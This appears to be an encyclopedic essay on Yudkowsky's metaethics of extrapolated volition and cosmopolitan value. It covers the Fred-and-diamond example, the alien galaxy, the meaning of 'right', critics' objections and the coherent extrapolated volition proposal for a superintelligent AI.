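# Extrapolated Volition and Cosmopolitan Value: Counting What We Would Come to Value with Better Understanding

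## What it means for something to have value we do not yet see

Cosmopolitan value is the value things have from a broad standpoint, one that accepts that unfamiliar beings and ways of life may be worth as much as our own. The term belongs to a debate in moral philosophy about things that people do not value now but would come to value if they knew more and thought for longer. The usual example is a strange alien civilisation. One family of theories, called volitional metaethics, holds that such things are already valuable, because what is valuable depends on what people's attitudes would become after the right sort of improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed a version he calls extrapolated volition. Some academic philosophers hold closely related theories, and others reject the whole approach.

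### Ethics and metaethics

Ethics here means the study of which things are good or right, including questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Metaethics is the study of what kind of property goodness or rightness is, including whether wrongness is a feature of the world, an expression of feeling or something else. *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015), a handbook chapter, compares the two fields to science and the philosophy of science.

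People can agree about what we should do while disagreeing about what goodness is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives the example of George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare, who all accepted some form of utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that we should do whatever brings about the most good) but had radically different views of what goodness is. J. L. Mackie defended scepticism about moral values in the first chapter of a book and worked out a utilitarian theory in the rest of it.

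Two people may agree that an alien civilisation deserves protection but disagree about why. One thinks it already had value before any human existed. The other thinks its value consists in how humans would regard it if they understood it. They will support the same decisions in most practical cases. But if humans never came to value the civilisation, however well they understood it, the first person could say that humans had failed to recognise its value, while the second would have to say that it had none.

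### Fred and the diamond

Volitional theories need a way to say that someone wants a thing he has not asked for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offers one, using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Asking for box A is Fred's decision, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

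A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him get it wrong so that he takes more care next time. On Yudkowsky's view, the helper should not just hand over A and consider the job done. He offers several explanations of why that would not help Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens A, and B would have made him happier. He will predictably regret choosing A but would be content with choosing B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because he thought it was that box. He would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact.

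All of these explanations apply in Fred's case, which makes it an easy one. In other cases, only some of them do. If a drug made Fred delighted with an empty box, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but it would still be true that he had wanted the diamond and would have chosen B had he known. What someone already wants can also differ from what he would choose with more knowledge. Suppose Fred eats octopus without a thought, then learns a good deal about how octopuses live, and stops. It was true all along that he would choose differently if he knew more. It is less clear whether he already wanted something to which the facts about octopuses were relevant. He may always have cared about suffering and never connected it with his dinner, or what he learned may have given him a concern he didn't have before.

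Yudkowsky uses "distance" as a rough measure of how far a person's volition lies from his present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, his present self would find it incomprehensible. Fred's volition for box B is so close that we skip the extrapolation and say that he wants box B.

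To show a case of greater distance, Yudkowsky moves Fred to the Islets of Langerhans (jokingly named after cell clusters in the pancreas), where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code this Fred would want for a benevolent AI. To answer, Fred would need more than simple facts. He would need whole disciplines unknown to the Islets, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. The education would take years, and different possible versions of Fred would probably come out of it and write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Even so, today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

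Yudkowsky thinks a person helping someone else should not go past the point where the other person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. That limit applies to how we treat Fred, but a theory of what is valuable can extrapolate a good deal further. Recognising the value of the alien civilisation takes much more extrapolation than the diamond case does.

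### The alien galaxy

Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value*, a short wiki entry last edited in January 2017, begins with the literal meaning of "cosmopolitan", of the city of the cosmos, and the attitude it suggests, which is to step out of a parochial standpoint and tolerate beings and ways that at first seem strange. It then restates the idea in terms of volitional metaethics. What humans value now may leave out some of what they would predictably come to value if they knew and understood more, thought for longer, became more intelligent, understood their own natures better and changed themselves in directions they thought right. Cosmopolitan value includes these further values. The word "predictably" excludes values that people might merely happen to pick up along the way. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value*, another copy of the entry, has a gloss that defines "value" as a placeholder for the speaker's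 future goals for intelligent life, rather than price or what is good for one particular person.

An example is an alien civilisation that at first looks completely bizarre to humans. They survey its galaxy and find few events they know how to value. If they really understood what was happening there, and also widened their circle of concern, they would see that the galaxy was worth no less than their own.

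Fred needed only a fact, but the observers in this story also have to make an effort to care about more than they did. One could ask why that effort counts as seeing better, since an effort to care about less (one's own nation only, say) would presumably also have effects. Yudkowsky's definition gives a partial answer when it refers to changes "in directions we thought were right", which leaves the direction to the person's own standards. Someone whose standards favour narrowing their concern would then narrow it, unless better knowledge changed their mind first.

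In the same entry, Yudkowsky makes a historical claim that does not rely on any particular metaethics. He writes that people have many times met others unlike themselves and found their ways repugnant or just confusing, but later came to care about them and learned that they had good things of their own. Looking back, people call this moral progress. Being cosmopolitan in this second sense means learning from the pattern and accepting in advance that other beings may have valuable lives even when we cannot easily understand them.

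Neither claim implies the other. A philosopher who thinks that value does not depend on human attitudes can accept all of the history and say that people were slowly discovering value that had been there from the start. Someone else might hold that the valuable is whatever we would come to value, but think that people's sympathies have shrunk as often as they have grown. The historical pattern also supports the verdict on the galaxy less than it seems to. The people who call the change an improvement are the people who changed, and they might well have said the same after a change for the worse. The strangers in Yudkowsky's pattern are also human, and the people who had despised them very often found something familiar once they knew them better, such as parents who loved their children and mourners at a grave.

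### Old values in unfamiliar places, and new values

Better understanding can show us that a stranger's life fits a value we already hold. It might also give us a new basic value, something we come to value for its own sake and not because it serves or fits a value we had before. Much of the argument over extrapolated volition depends on the difference between the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of desire. An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. What some philosophers call a realizer desire is for something that would count as an instance of what one wants intrinsically. Suppose a drunk is making noise under your window and you want to resist the urge to yell at him. If you want this because he might respond by throwing a rock through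 the window, the desire is instrumental. If you want it because you care about being civil and tolerant, it is a realizer desire, since keeping quiet is an instance of civility rather than a means to it.

It is fairly easy to explain how we acquire new desires of either derived sort. We already want something for its own sake, we work out that another thing would make it more likely or would be a case of it, and we come to want that other thing too. Fred changes his mind about the boxes in this way. His desire for the diamond doesn't change, but he learns which box would satisfy it.

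Psychological hedonists don't need to explain how we acquire new intrinsic desires, because they believe that each of us has only one, for pleasure, and is born with it. Philosophers who think we have more must explain cases like the encyclopedia's example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets (an ice hockey team) to succeed, and wants this for its own sake. Ben wasn't born with this desire, so he must have acquired it, and philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can ever produce an intrinsic desire.

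Ben's case is a problem for a careless form of volitional metaethics. Before he was a fan, it may have been true that he would come to care about the team, but hardly anyone would infer that its victories already had a value he did not see. A defender will reply that the theory never had to count Ben's new desire, because he became a fan through habit and company, without coming to understand anything better. This is a good reply as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on distinguishing better understanding from mere change. Fred can check for the diamond by opening the box, but when a value is new and basic, there is no older value that plainly covers the case and could be used to check the result.

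The alien galaxy could be a case of either kind. Perhaps its inhabitants love and grieve, but so slowly, or through such odd chemistry, that humans would notice only after long study. They would then have found another instance of what they already care about. Most theories of value can count such a galaxy as valuable without appealing to extrapolated volition. But suppose the inhabitants have nothing like love, grief, pleasure or curiosity, and their lives center on something for which humans have no concept. Suppose also that humans who fully understood this thing would come to care about it for its own sake. Volitional metaethics then implies that it is valuable now. This is the distinctive and contestable part of the theory. The history of moral progress gives it only limited support, because much of that history consists of people finding love and grief where they had not looked for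 them.

Yudkowsky does not say which kind of galaxy he has in mind. He describes it as short on events that we "intuitively understood how to value", which fits the aliens who love and grieve in unrecognisable ways, but he also mentions changing ourselves, which suggests something more radical.

The boundary is blurred in places, partly because it depends on how broadly we describe people's current values. Someone who values only human friendship would need a new value to care about the aliens, while someone who values any mind that leads a life it would endorse already has a value that covers them. Reasoning might lead a person from the narrow value to the wide one. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) keeps a suggestion from his earlier work that we can criticise some intrinsic desires for not being general or not cohering with the rest. On this view, a person who cared separately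 about humans, apes and whales would be under some pressure to care about conscious creatures as such, including the aliens if they were conscious. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, a student essay on an earlier statement of Smith's view, objects that reason does not require this step. A man who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas makes no mistake if he does not like dogs in general.

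Smith also discusses an intermediate case, which he credits to the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person may not desire a thing that he would desire for its own sake if he vividly imagined it. Smith interprets this as a kind of incoherence, because the person is already disposed to take pleasure in the thing when he pictures it but does not yet desire it. A value gained in this way would be a new motive arising from a disposition he already had. Likewise, if the alien galaxy would please us once we imagined it properly, our caring about it would arise from dispositions we have now. Williams himself, as Hills summarises him, thought that deliberation can add and remove desires but always works from motives the person already has. It could not produce a value unconnected to those motives, and on Williams's account such a value would give the person no reason to act.

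Something can be strange without being valuable. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly intelligent agent whose only goal, according to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizer* (Yudkowsky) adds that the agent always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips, and that it would not change its goal because doing so would lead to fewer. The cosmopolitans Yudkowsky speaks for predict that anyone who really understood what such an agent did with a universe would be horrified, though not everyone shares their confidence.

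Extrapolated volition most closely resembles the ideal-adviser theories of academic philosophy, according to which a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and free of error (Peter Railton, quoted in Murphy 1999). Robust realists reject the shared idea that value depends on what we would want. They hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are or would become, and that understanding only reveals their value. Others hold that aliens have claims of their own on us, which would stand even if we never came to value the aliens. The disagreement among these views is largely about which changes of mind count as improvements, whether reflection leads different people to the same values, and whether very strange minds would prove valuable to someone who understood them.

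## The view that "right" names what our values would become

Extrapolated volition is a theory of what the word "right" means. According to Yudkowsky, someone who asks "What is right?" is asking, so far as the question means anything, for the output of a certain function. This function takes a description of a possible situation and returns an answer, such as how good the situation is or which act would be right in it. It is what the person's present way of deciding would become if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky set out the theory in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the culmination of a long series of blog posts, and restated it in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012).

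### What we already believe about rightness

Yudkowsky wants an account of "right" that keeps as many as possible of the beliefs people hold about it before they do any philosophy. One is that we can be wrong about what is right. An uneven division of a pie might be unfair even if none of the people eating it notices. Another is that we can learn what is right. His usual example is slavery. People once thought they should enslave defeated enemies, and we now say they made a moral error.

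Another belief is that changing what someone thinks is right does not change what is right. If a pill would make you think it right to murder children in secret, taking it would not make the murders right, so you could not justify taking it on the grounds that they would be.

We also have beliefs about what sort of thing can be good. The philosopher William Frankena listed many things that seem worth having for their own sake, including life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. We may be wrong about some of them, but surely not so wrong that the list should contain only paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks we know something similar about methods of deciding what is right. "Adopt whichever way of deciding what is right would lead to the most paperclips" does not seem a possible answer either.

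He makes this point against people who claim to know nothing about morality, as he once did. He asks how they know that morality isn't just doing whatever Emperor Ming says. Anyone who rejects that rule must have some idea of what would count as morality. The argument works well against people who dismiss ordinary morality as unjustified while relying on a standard of justification. It has less force against a sceptic who also suspends judgement about Emperor Ming, though few sceptics live that way.

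Yudkowsky rejects one way of keeping all these beliefs, which is to suppose that rightness is an extra property of things, like an invisible tag that we perceive imperfectly. On that view, we go wrong by misreading the tag and learn by looking harder, and the pill would only make us worse at reading it. He thinks that no such tags exist, that our brains could not detect them if they did, and that it is hard to see how evolution would have made us care about them. It is also unclear why we should obey such a tag if we found one.

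In the 2012 essay, Yudkowsky makes a related argument about a stone tablet inscribed with the moral law. If the tablet were recarved to recommend killing babies, killing babies would not become good. Atheists have long used this argument against the idea that morality comes from God's commands, and Yudkowsky extends it to every physical thing. If no rearrangement of matter could make the killing good, then rightness is logical rather than physical. This counts against anyone who thinks a physical object could determine what is right, but robust realists don't think that. Most of them also hold that the basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so they can accept the argument. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on his other objections to their view, about how we would detect such a property and why we would care about it.

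### Counting apples

Yudkowsky models rightness on number. Six apples on a table carry no tag reading "six", yet there are six of them. In Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, Death challenges Susan to grind the universe to powder and show him one atom of justice. Yudkowsky thinks she should have answered with arithmetic. The product of a heap of two apples and a heap of three is six, even though no one could find that six in the powder either.

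The number of apples on a table has much in common with rightness as we think of it. You can believe there are six and be wrong, and you can count again and correct yourself. There were six before anyone came into the room. If a pill makes you see seven, there are still six on the table, and changing the number requires doing something to the apples. We also know roughly how eyes and brains count and why humans started counting, but no one can give a similar explanation for the tags. Someone who often miscounts and has no idea what numbers are can still be sure that the number of apples is not a paperclip.

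A fact can be independent of your mind even though your mind is a good guide to it. Suppose a superintelligence worked out how many grains of sand you would count on a beach if you had all the relevant knowledge and could think very quickly. It would then know how many grains there are. Your brain doesn't affect the amount of sand, but it is trying to count the grains, so the conclusion it would reach under good conditions is information about the sand. Yudkowsky thinks the conclusions we would reach about right and wrong under good conditions are likewise information about right and wrong.

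With the apples, we know what rule we are applying, but *The Meaning of Right* describes someone who doesn't know the rule he is applying. He automatically sees any group of objects as having a certain look, which depends on the remainder when their number is divided by five, so seventeen objects look the same to him as two. He may not know how to count, and just has a word for each of the five looks. Although he would be wrong to think that the look is a separate physical attribute, like an electric charge, he is right when he says that the two groups have the same look, because a definite rule settles the matter even if he can't state it. Yudkowsky thinks we are in this position with the word "right".

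These comparisons show that questions about a property can have true answers even if the property is not an ingredient of the physical world. They leave open whether rightness is such a property. When two people disagree about how many apples there are, we assume that both are counting and that counting has one correct result. When they disagree about what is right, it isn't obvious that they are asking the same question or that it has one correct answer.

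### The larger function

Yudkowsky explains "should" using a simple planning machine that saves children's lives. When a train is heading for a child on the tracks, the machine works backwards from the outcome in which the child lives to flipping the switch that stops the train, then to pulling the string that flips the switch, then to pushing the button that pulls the string. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". For a human, he says, it stands for a "huge blob of a computation" that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else.

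If the function contained only our present values, we could learn little about what is right beyond what satisfies those values. Yudkowsky therefore also includes the arguments that would sway us if we heard them. Our present values then approximate the morality we would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

Yudkowsky describes three main directions of extrapolation. The first is more knowledge, which means having more true beliefs about the facts and about the consequences of one's actions, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was. The second is considering more arguments and judging their validity better. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The third is more self-understanding, along with some self-control. Yudkowsky imagines a man who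 wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he wants this out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Yudkowsky admits that self-control raises the further question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

Some things change people's minds without giving them good reasons. For example, a pattern of rotating spirals on a screen might conceivably interfere with a viewer's brain and leave him with new convictions. Yudkowsky uses the person's own standards to exclude such influences. The function includes the conditions the person would endorse for distinguishing a valid argument from something that merely changes his mind. The theory depends on whether anyone's standards are good enough for this, which is a hard question.

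A reader of the 2008 post asked what it means for an argument to "sway" us. If it means that the argument moves us to act, then morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through. The theory needs this reading, because the alternative, that we merely come to agree that an act is "moral", uses the word the theory is supposed to explain. But what a person would want after thinking everything through includes many things that have little to do with morality in the usual sense, such as what he would like for lunch. Another comment in the same discussion proposes a separate word for the part of our values that is social and that we expect others to share. For cosmopolitan value, the wider sense that covers everything we would want is more useful, because the question is whether a thing is worth having in the universe at all, not just whether anyone has a duty towards it.

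### The murder pill

As it stands, the theory has trouble with the pill. If "right" meant "whatever the speaker's values would become", then someone who had taken the pill could say that murder was now right, because his values would develop from a murderous starting point. Yudkowsky avoids this by distinguishing between two kinds of function. Write R(m, a) for a function that takes a mind m and an act a, extrapolates the mind, and applies the resulting values to the act. If you put in a different mind, you may get a different verdict on the same act. Now let m₀ be the mind that the speaker actually has at the moment of speaking, and keep it fixed. This leaves a function of the act alone:

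R₀(a) = R(m₀, a)

On Yudkowsky's view, "right" means R₀. When you imagine having taken the pill, you imagine having a different mind, but you still judge the murders by R₀, by which they are wrong. Your imagined self would want to do something other than what is right. Yudkowsky compares this with two ways of using the word "sexy". It can describe how attractive someone is to a particular admirer, in which case we have to specify the admirer, or it can refer to one particular standard of sexiness, which stays the same even if an admirer's taste changes.

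The speaker's mind determines which function the word "right" refers to, but the output of that function, R₀, does not depend on later changes to the speaker's mind. Yudkowsky can therefore say both that morality comes only from minds like ours and that we could not make murder right by changing our minds. It also follows that you could learn about right and wrong from a good enough model of your own mind. If a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI told you that after long thought you would not want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether it is right to eat them. You would not learn this from a forecast of what you would want after taking the pill.

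The function is fixed for one person at one moment, but things other than pills can change people's minds. Fred stopped eating octopus after learning how octopuses live. If his earlier function already took account of those facts and the arguments they support, his earlier and later functions give the same answer about octopuses, and he can easily say that he used to be wrong. But if his new concern came from habit or the people around him, the two functions may give different answers. He is then a little like the man who has taken the pill, except that the change seems to us harmless or even admirable.

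### What follows for the alien galaxy

Suppose humans would judge the bizarre alien galaxy to be worth at least as much as their own if they knew everything that happens there and had heard every argument they would accept as valid. On this theory, the galaxy is already valuable, even though nobody has worked that out, just as a long multiplication has a correct answer before anyone calculates it. An observer who calls the galaxy worthless is wrong, even if nobody ever corrects him, in the same way as someone who gets the multiplication wrong.

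The extrapolation never has to take place. The aliens' galaxy would be worth just as much if humanity died out next year without having understood them, or if a pill made every human indifferent to everything that was not human. These cases make it seem less odd that human attitudes should have anything to do with the value of creatures so far away. Human minds determine what we are asking when we ask whether the galaxy is valuable, but nothing humans later do or feel can change the answer.

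This is less reassuring if the function would give the galaxy no value. The galaxy would then have no value in our sense of the word, whatever its inhabitants thought of their own lives. Their opinion would matter only if our function gave it some weight.

The case is harder if the observers would have to change themselves to see what was valuable in the galaxy. Yudkowsky's description of cosmopolitan value allows for such a change. If the observers' present standards would approve of it, their present function can take account of the values it leads to. Otherwise, their loving the galaxy after the change would not be evidence of its value, just as wanting to murder after taking the murder pill is not evidence that murder is right.

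### Where the theory stands in metaethics

Yudkowsky classifies the theory as cognitivist, meaning that moral statements are true or false and that we can have mistaken beliefs about them. He calls it naturalist because it adds no irreducible moral property to the world, and reductionist because a computer could in principle work out what is right. He also counts it as a form of moral realism because there is a fact of the matter about how right something is, though this is a weaker claim than robust realism.

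The theory is also externalist, by which Yudkowsky means that a valid moral argument need not persuade everyone who is not making a mistake. A paperclip maximizer could understand our arguments perfectly and, without error, go on making paperclips. It would not be disagreeing with us about what is right, because it is working out what leads to paperclips. He argues that if we insisted that valid arguments must persuade everyone, we would have to conclude either that there are no valid moral arguments or that all reasonable minds must find paperclips pointless, even though nobody could show where the maximizer's reasoning went wrong. Philosophers often use "internalism" for a different claim, that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has at least some motivation to do it. The paperclip maximizer is no counterexample to that claim, since it makes no such judgements.

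Any theory that identifies goodness with a natural property has to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore pointed out that, whatever property someone proposes, we can agree that a thing has it and still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. He thought this question would be trivial if the property were goodness. It does not sound trivial to ask, "My extrapolated volition favours this, but is it right?"

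Yudkowsky replies that two expressions can stand for the same thing even though it may take a lot of thought to see that they do. In *The Meaning of Right* he compares "that big function" and "right" to two pointers (in programming, a pointer gives the location of a piece of data) that lead to the same computation. If we could write out in full what each stands for, we would get A = A. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he adds that the question would still feel open even if someone showed us the function, because we can't read our own source code and the written version would not resemble our feeling of rightness.

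This explains how the theory could be true even though Moore's question seems open. But it gives little reason to believe the theory, since anyone who identified rightness with some other complicated function could say the same. The positive case for extrapolated volition has to come from how well it preserves the beliefs about rightness that Yudkowsky began with.

### Do we all mean the same function?

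In his remark about pointers, Yudkowsky assumes that you and I refer to the same computation when we say "right". One reader of the 2008 post replied that each of us may instead be referring to our own function, whereas people ordinarily assume that everyone means the same thing by the word.

Another reader illustrated the objection with Bob and Sally. If both were fully rational and well informed, Bob's function would come down to whether an act satisfies as many preferences as possible, and Sally's to whether it follows a rule that a rational agent could will everyone to follow. Each function is fixed, but that does not answer the objection, because the functions differ and neither person can claim to have the better one. The same reader asked about the Nazis. They may have had the same function as the rest of us and been badly wrong about what it implied, partly because of false beliefs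 about the Jews. But if their function was different and we still want to call it worse, we seem to need some further standard for saying so.

The philosopher Richard Chappell gave a more technical version of the complaint. He thought Yudkowsky had moved the subjectivity out of what "right" means and into the explanation of why it means that. On Yudkowsky's account, if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer, he would be speaking a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right" was true. Chappell and an actual serial killer would therefore be talking past each other. So would one person before and after taking the murder pill. He first truly says that murder would still be wrong after the pill, and once he has taken it he may truly say, in his new sense of the word, that murder is right.

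Yudkowsky replies in part that he is not making a claim about words. In the 2012 essay, three people find a pie in unclaimed territory, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Wanting it does not make that division fair, and neither would everyone thinking it fair. Zaire could call his own plan "fair", but an equal division would still have the property that Yudkowsky was talking about. In *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky tells Chappell that he is not trying to talk about language use, or about human brains and desires. This answers the simplest charge of relativism well. The theory does not imply that murder is right for the killer, and if the killer calls it right in his own sense of the word, we can still say that it is wrong in ours. But Chappell's complaint was that the two sides no longer disagree, and this part of the reply does not restore the disagreement.

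Yudkowsky denies that anyone can simply read off what their own function implies. A short computer program can run for an enormous time before it stops, and its author may have no idea what it will produce. Likewise, a man who is sure that morality forbids abortion may be wrong about the output of his own morality. He may have false beliefs about what fetuses can perceive, or have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He may have rejected the religion he grew up with without realising that it still influences how he weighs the considerations. Someone who argues with him can point out these mistakes, and if the two share a function, they are arguing about the same thing.

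Yudkowsky also expects humans to have much in common because their brains are built alike. If three humans are dividing a pie, for example, all of them will think of splitting it equally. A psychopath might share our frame of reference too, if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to say that we have nothing to argue about with another human, and he would say so only of agents like the paperclip maximizer.

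People with different values don't necessarily disagree about morality. A comment in the rerun discussion of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes a family man and a super-athlete with different ideas of what is important. They might still agree that the family man should go to his sister's concert tonight and that the athlete should exercise. According to the comment, they would really disagree if their extrapolated ideas of justice differed, but nobody has shown that those ideas do differ.

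All this makes it less likely that the people we argue with mean something different by "right", but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Yudkowsky himself says that what two people would believe after learning all the facts and thinking for a million years might be much closer than what they believe now, "Or it might not." If one person's function gave the alien galaxy great value and another's gave it none, they could both learn everything about it, make no mistakes, and still make opposite claims that were each true in the speaker's own sense. A single person's function might also fail to settle the matter if its answer depended on the order in which the person heard the arguments.

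Chappell's further objection would stand even if every human had the same function. On Yudkowsky's view, I may not know what my fundamental values are, but I can know in advance that, properly extrapolated, they are right. Chappell finds this infallibility implausible. A defender could say that most of our doubts about our own values survive. I can still worry that I am cruel without realising it, which would mean worrying that, if I saw part of myself clearly, I would condemn it by the rest of my values. But on this theory I can't worry that everything I would come to value, after all the learning and argument I would accept, might still be wrong. Chappell thinks that morality has to leave room for that worry, because we are trying to match a standard outside ourselves, and that if there is no such standard, we should conclude that there are no moral facts. Yudkowsky thinks we have no reason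 to want such a standard. Even if a great light in the sky told us to prefer pain to happiness, he writes, it would still be our own decision whether to follow it.

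## How coherent extrapolated volition would count what we do not yet value

According to the theory of rightness in Yudkowsky's blog posts, the value of the alien galaxy depends on a function that nobody can yet work out. People still have to decide what to do about the galaxy, together with others whose functions may differ from their own. Yudkowsky had proposed a procedure for such decisions four years before those posts, in the paper that introduced Fred and his diamond. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A very powerful AI would estimate what every living human would want after certain improvements, then act on any wishes that these improved people largely shared.

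CEV does not define what is right. Yudkowsky writes that its output would have "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. If your improved self would treasure the galaxy but most other people's improved selves would not, the galaxy would still be valuable in your sense of the word under the metaethical theory, but the AI might do nothing for it.

### Why not write down what we value?

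A simpler plan would be to list the good things and build an AI that promotes them. Yudkowsky thinks that even a careful list would omit most of what people care about now. He imagines human values as a sum of components, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Ten commandments would capture rough versions of the first ten components at best. The AI would ignore the other 235, and might keep everyone safe at the cost of their liberty. (The numbers are only for illustration, and he doesn't think human psychology really runs on such a function.)

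Even if we studied people until the list was complete, it would contain only what they value today, and Yudkowsky suspects that we are making serious moral mistakes. He points out how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks whether we will look like barbarians in a few years. Some practice that seems normal and harmless to us, as slavery once did to many people, may be a crime. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. He wants the AI to extrapolate far enough that we realise with horror what we have been doing.

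Slavery is an imperfect comparison, because it never seemed harmless to the slaves. An AI that consulted everyone alive in 1800 would have found millions of people who already valued the freedom that slaveholders denied them. Caged chimpanzees are more like the inhabitants of the alien galaxy, because the AI would not consult the volitions of either. Both can count only if humans care about them, now or after extrapolation. The argument is also about wrongs that we would want to stop, so it gives us more reason to suspect that we are unknowingly doing harm than that we are failing to promote some great good.

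Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the proposal, presents a thought experiment in which ancient Greeks program a superintelligence. If they gave it their own values, it would pursue glorious deaths in battle. They could instead have it predict what people would believe in a thousand years and adopt those beliefs. But the AI would influence those beliefs, and if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into a state of bliss while trying to modify their brains. The Greeks need to specify which kinds of change count as progress before they know where it leads.

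### What each clause could add

The 2004 paper specifies these changes in a series of clauses, the first of which is that people "knew more". One fact was enough in the diamond case. People could also learn that a cloud of gas in the alien galaxy was a crowd of slow-thinking creatures who mourned their dead. Nobody values the cloud now, but most people would if they knew this, because they already care about creatures who mourn.

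Yudkowsky also describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. This Fred would still be indignant to find box A empty, so his volition is muddled. Someone could be muddled in the same way about the cloud if he refused to hear that anyone might live there but would be appalled to learn that he had helped destroy its inhabitants.

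The second clause is that people "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better, with more neurons or computing power. Suppose someone wants to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. His preferred method would change, but he would want the banana as much as ever. Longer thought might also lead him to care about new things. If he believes that suffering matters wherever it occurs, he may need years to see what that implies about creatures who live a million times more slowly than he does. A larger mind might also come to love alien music with ten thousand interlocking voices, which no human could now follow. But it would be less like anyone alive today, and harder for them to understand.

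Next, the AI would consider what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. With less hatred, he would repudiate the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

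Here the clause removes a desire, but it could also add one when people don't care about something because of a trait they dislike in themselves. Suppose the aliens are slimy, and humans find them too disgusting to watch for long. If the humans wish they were less squeamish, the AI would extrapolate them without the squeamishness, and some might grow fond of what they saw. If they are proud of their disgust, this clause gives the AI no reason to remove it. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. He hopes extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature, though he admits he isn't sure.

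The AI would also suppose that people "had grown up farther together", because someone who made all his decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what he would come to want. This clause could matter a great deal for unfamiliar values, since few people would come to love the blues without hearing someone else play, and it might take a community of translators and enthusiasts to show humans what was good about an alien way of life. Company can also make people worse, so Yudkowsky allows CEV to leave out some social influences, such as those that would produce the most appealing trash television.

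Finally, the AI would extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". It would determine which of his desires Fred wants it to take into account before working out what his volition favours. This might help the aliens if Fred would disown a prejudice against them, or work against them if he would not want the AI to include any love for aliens he acquired through a strange alteration of his brain.

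The AI has to start from Fred's present standards because it has nothing else to start from. In Yudkowsky's example, if nobody has yet said what the made-up word "flongy" means, Fred can't find a definition by consulting a flongier version of himself. But the AI could work out how Fred would define wisdom after learning more and thinking faster, and then how that wiser Fred would define it. Each round moves further from Fred's present standards, and after many rounds a new basic value could emerge, as long as the person at each stage would accept the standards that led to the next.

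### Spread, muddle and agreement

Distance, as in the case of Fred on the Islets, measures how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to their present self. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the volition is. There is no spread if you will certainly want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if you have a 30% chance of wanting one. "Muddle" measures self-contradiction. You are muddled about bananas if you wouldn't want one when given it but would complain if you didn't get it.

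A volition can be very distant without much spread. For example, it might be almost certain that you would come to value the alien galaxy, even though you could not now understand why. The wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. Yudkowsky says that someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if he hasn't decided what sort of person he wants to be, that uncertainty could affect millions of his later choices.

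Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle on the point in question and no strong disagreement to counter it. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Blocking an agreement should be easier than creating one. Where people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

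Because the strength of a preference counts, a few people could protect something that most people ignored. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who should not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence. Likewise, a few humans who would come to love the alien galaxy might save it if nobody else had much use for it.

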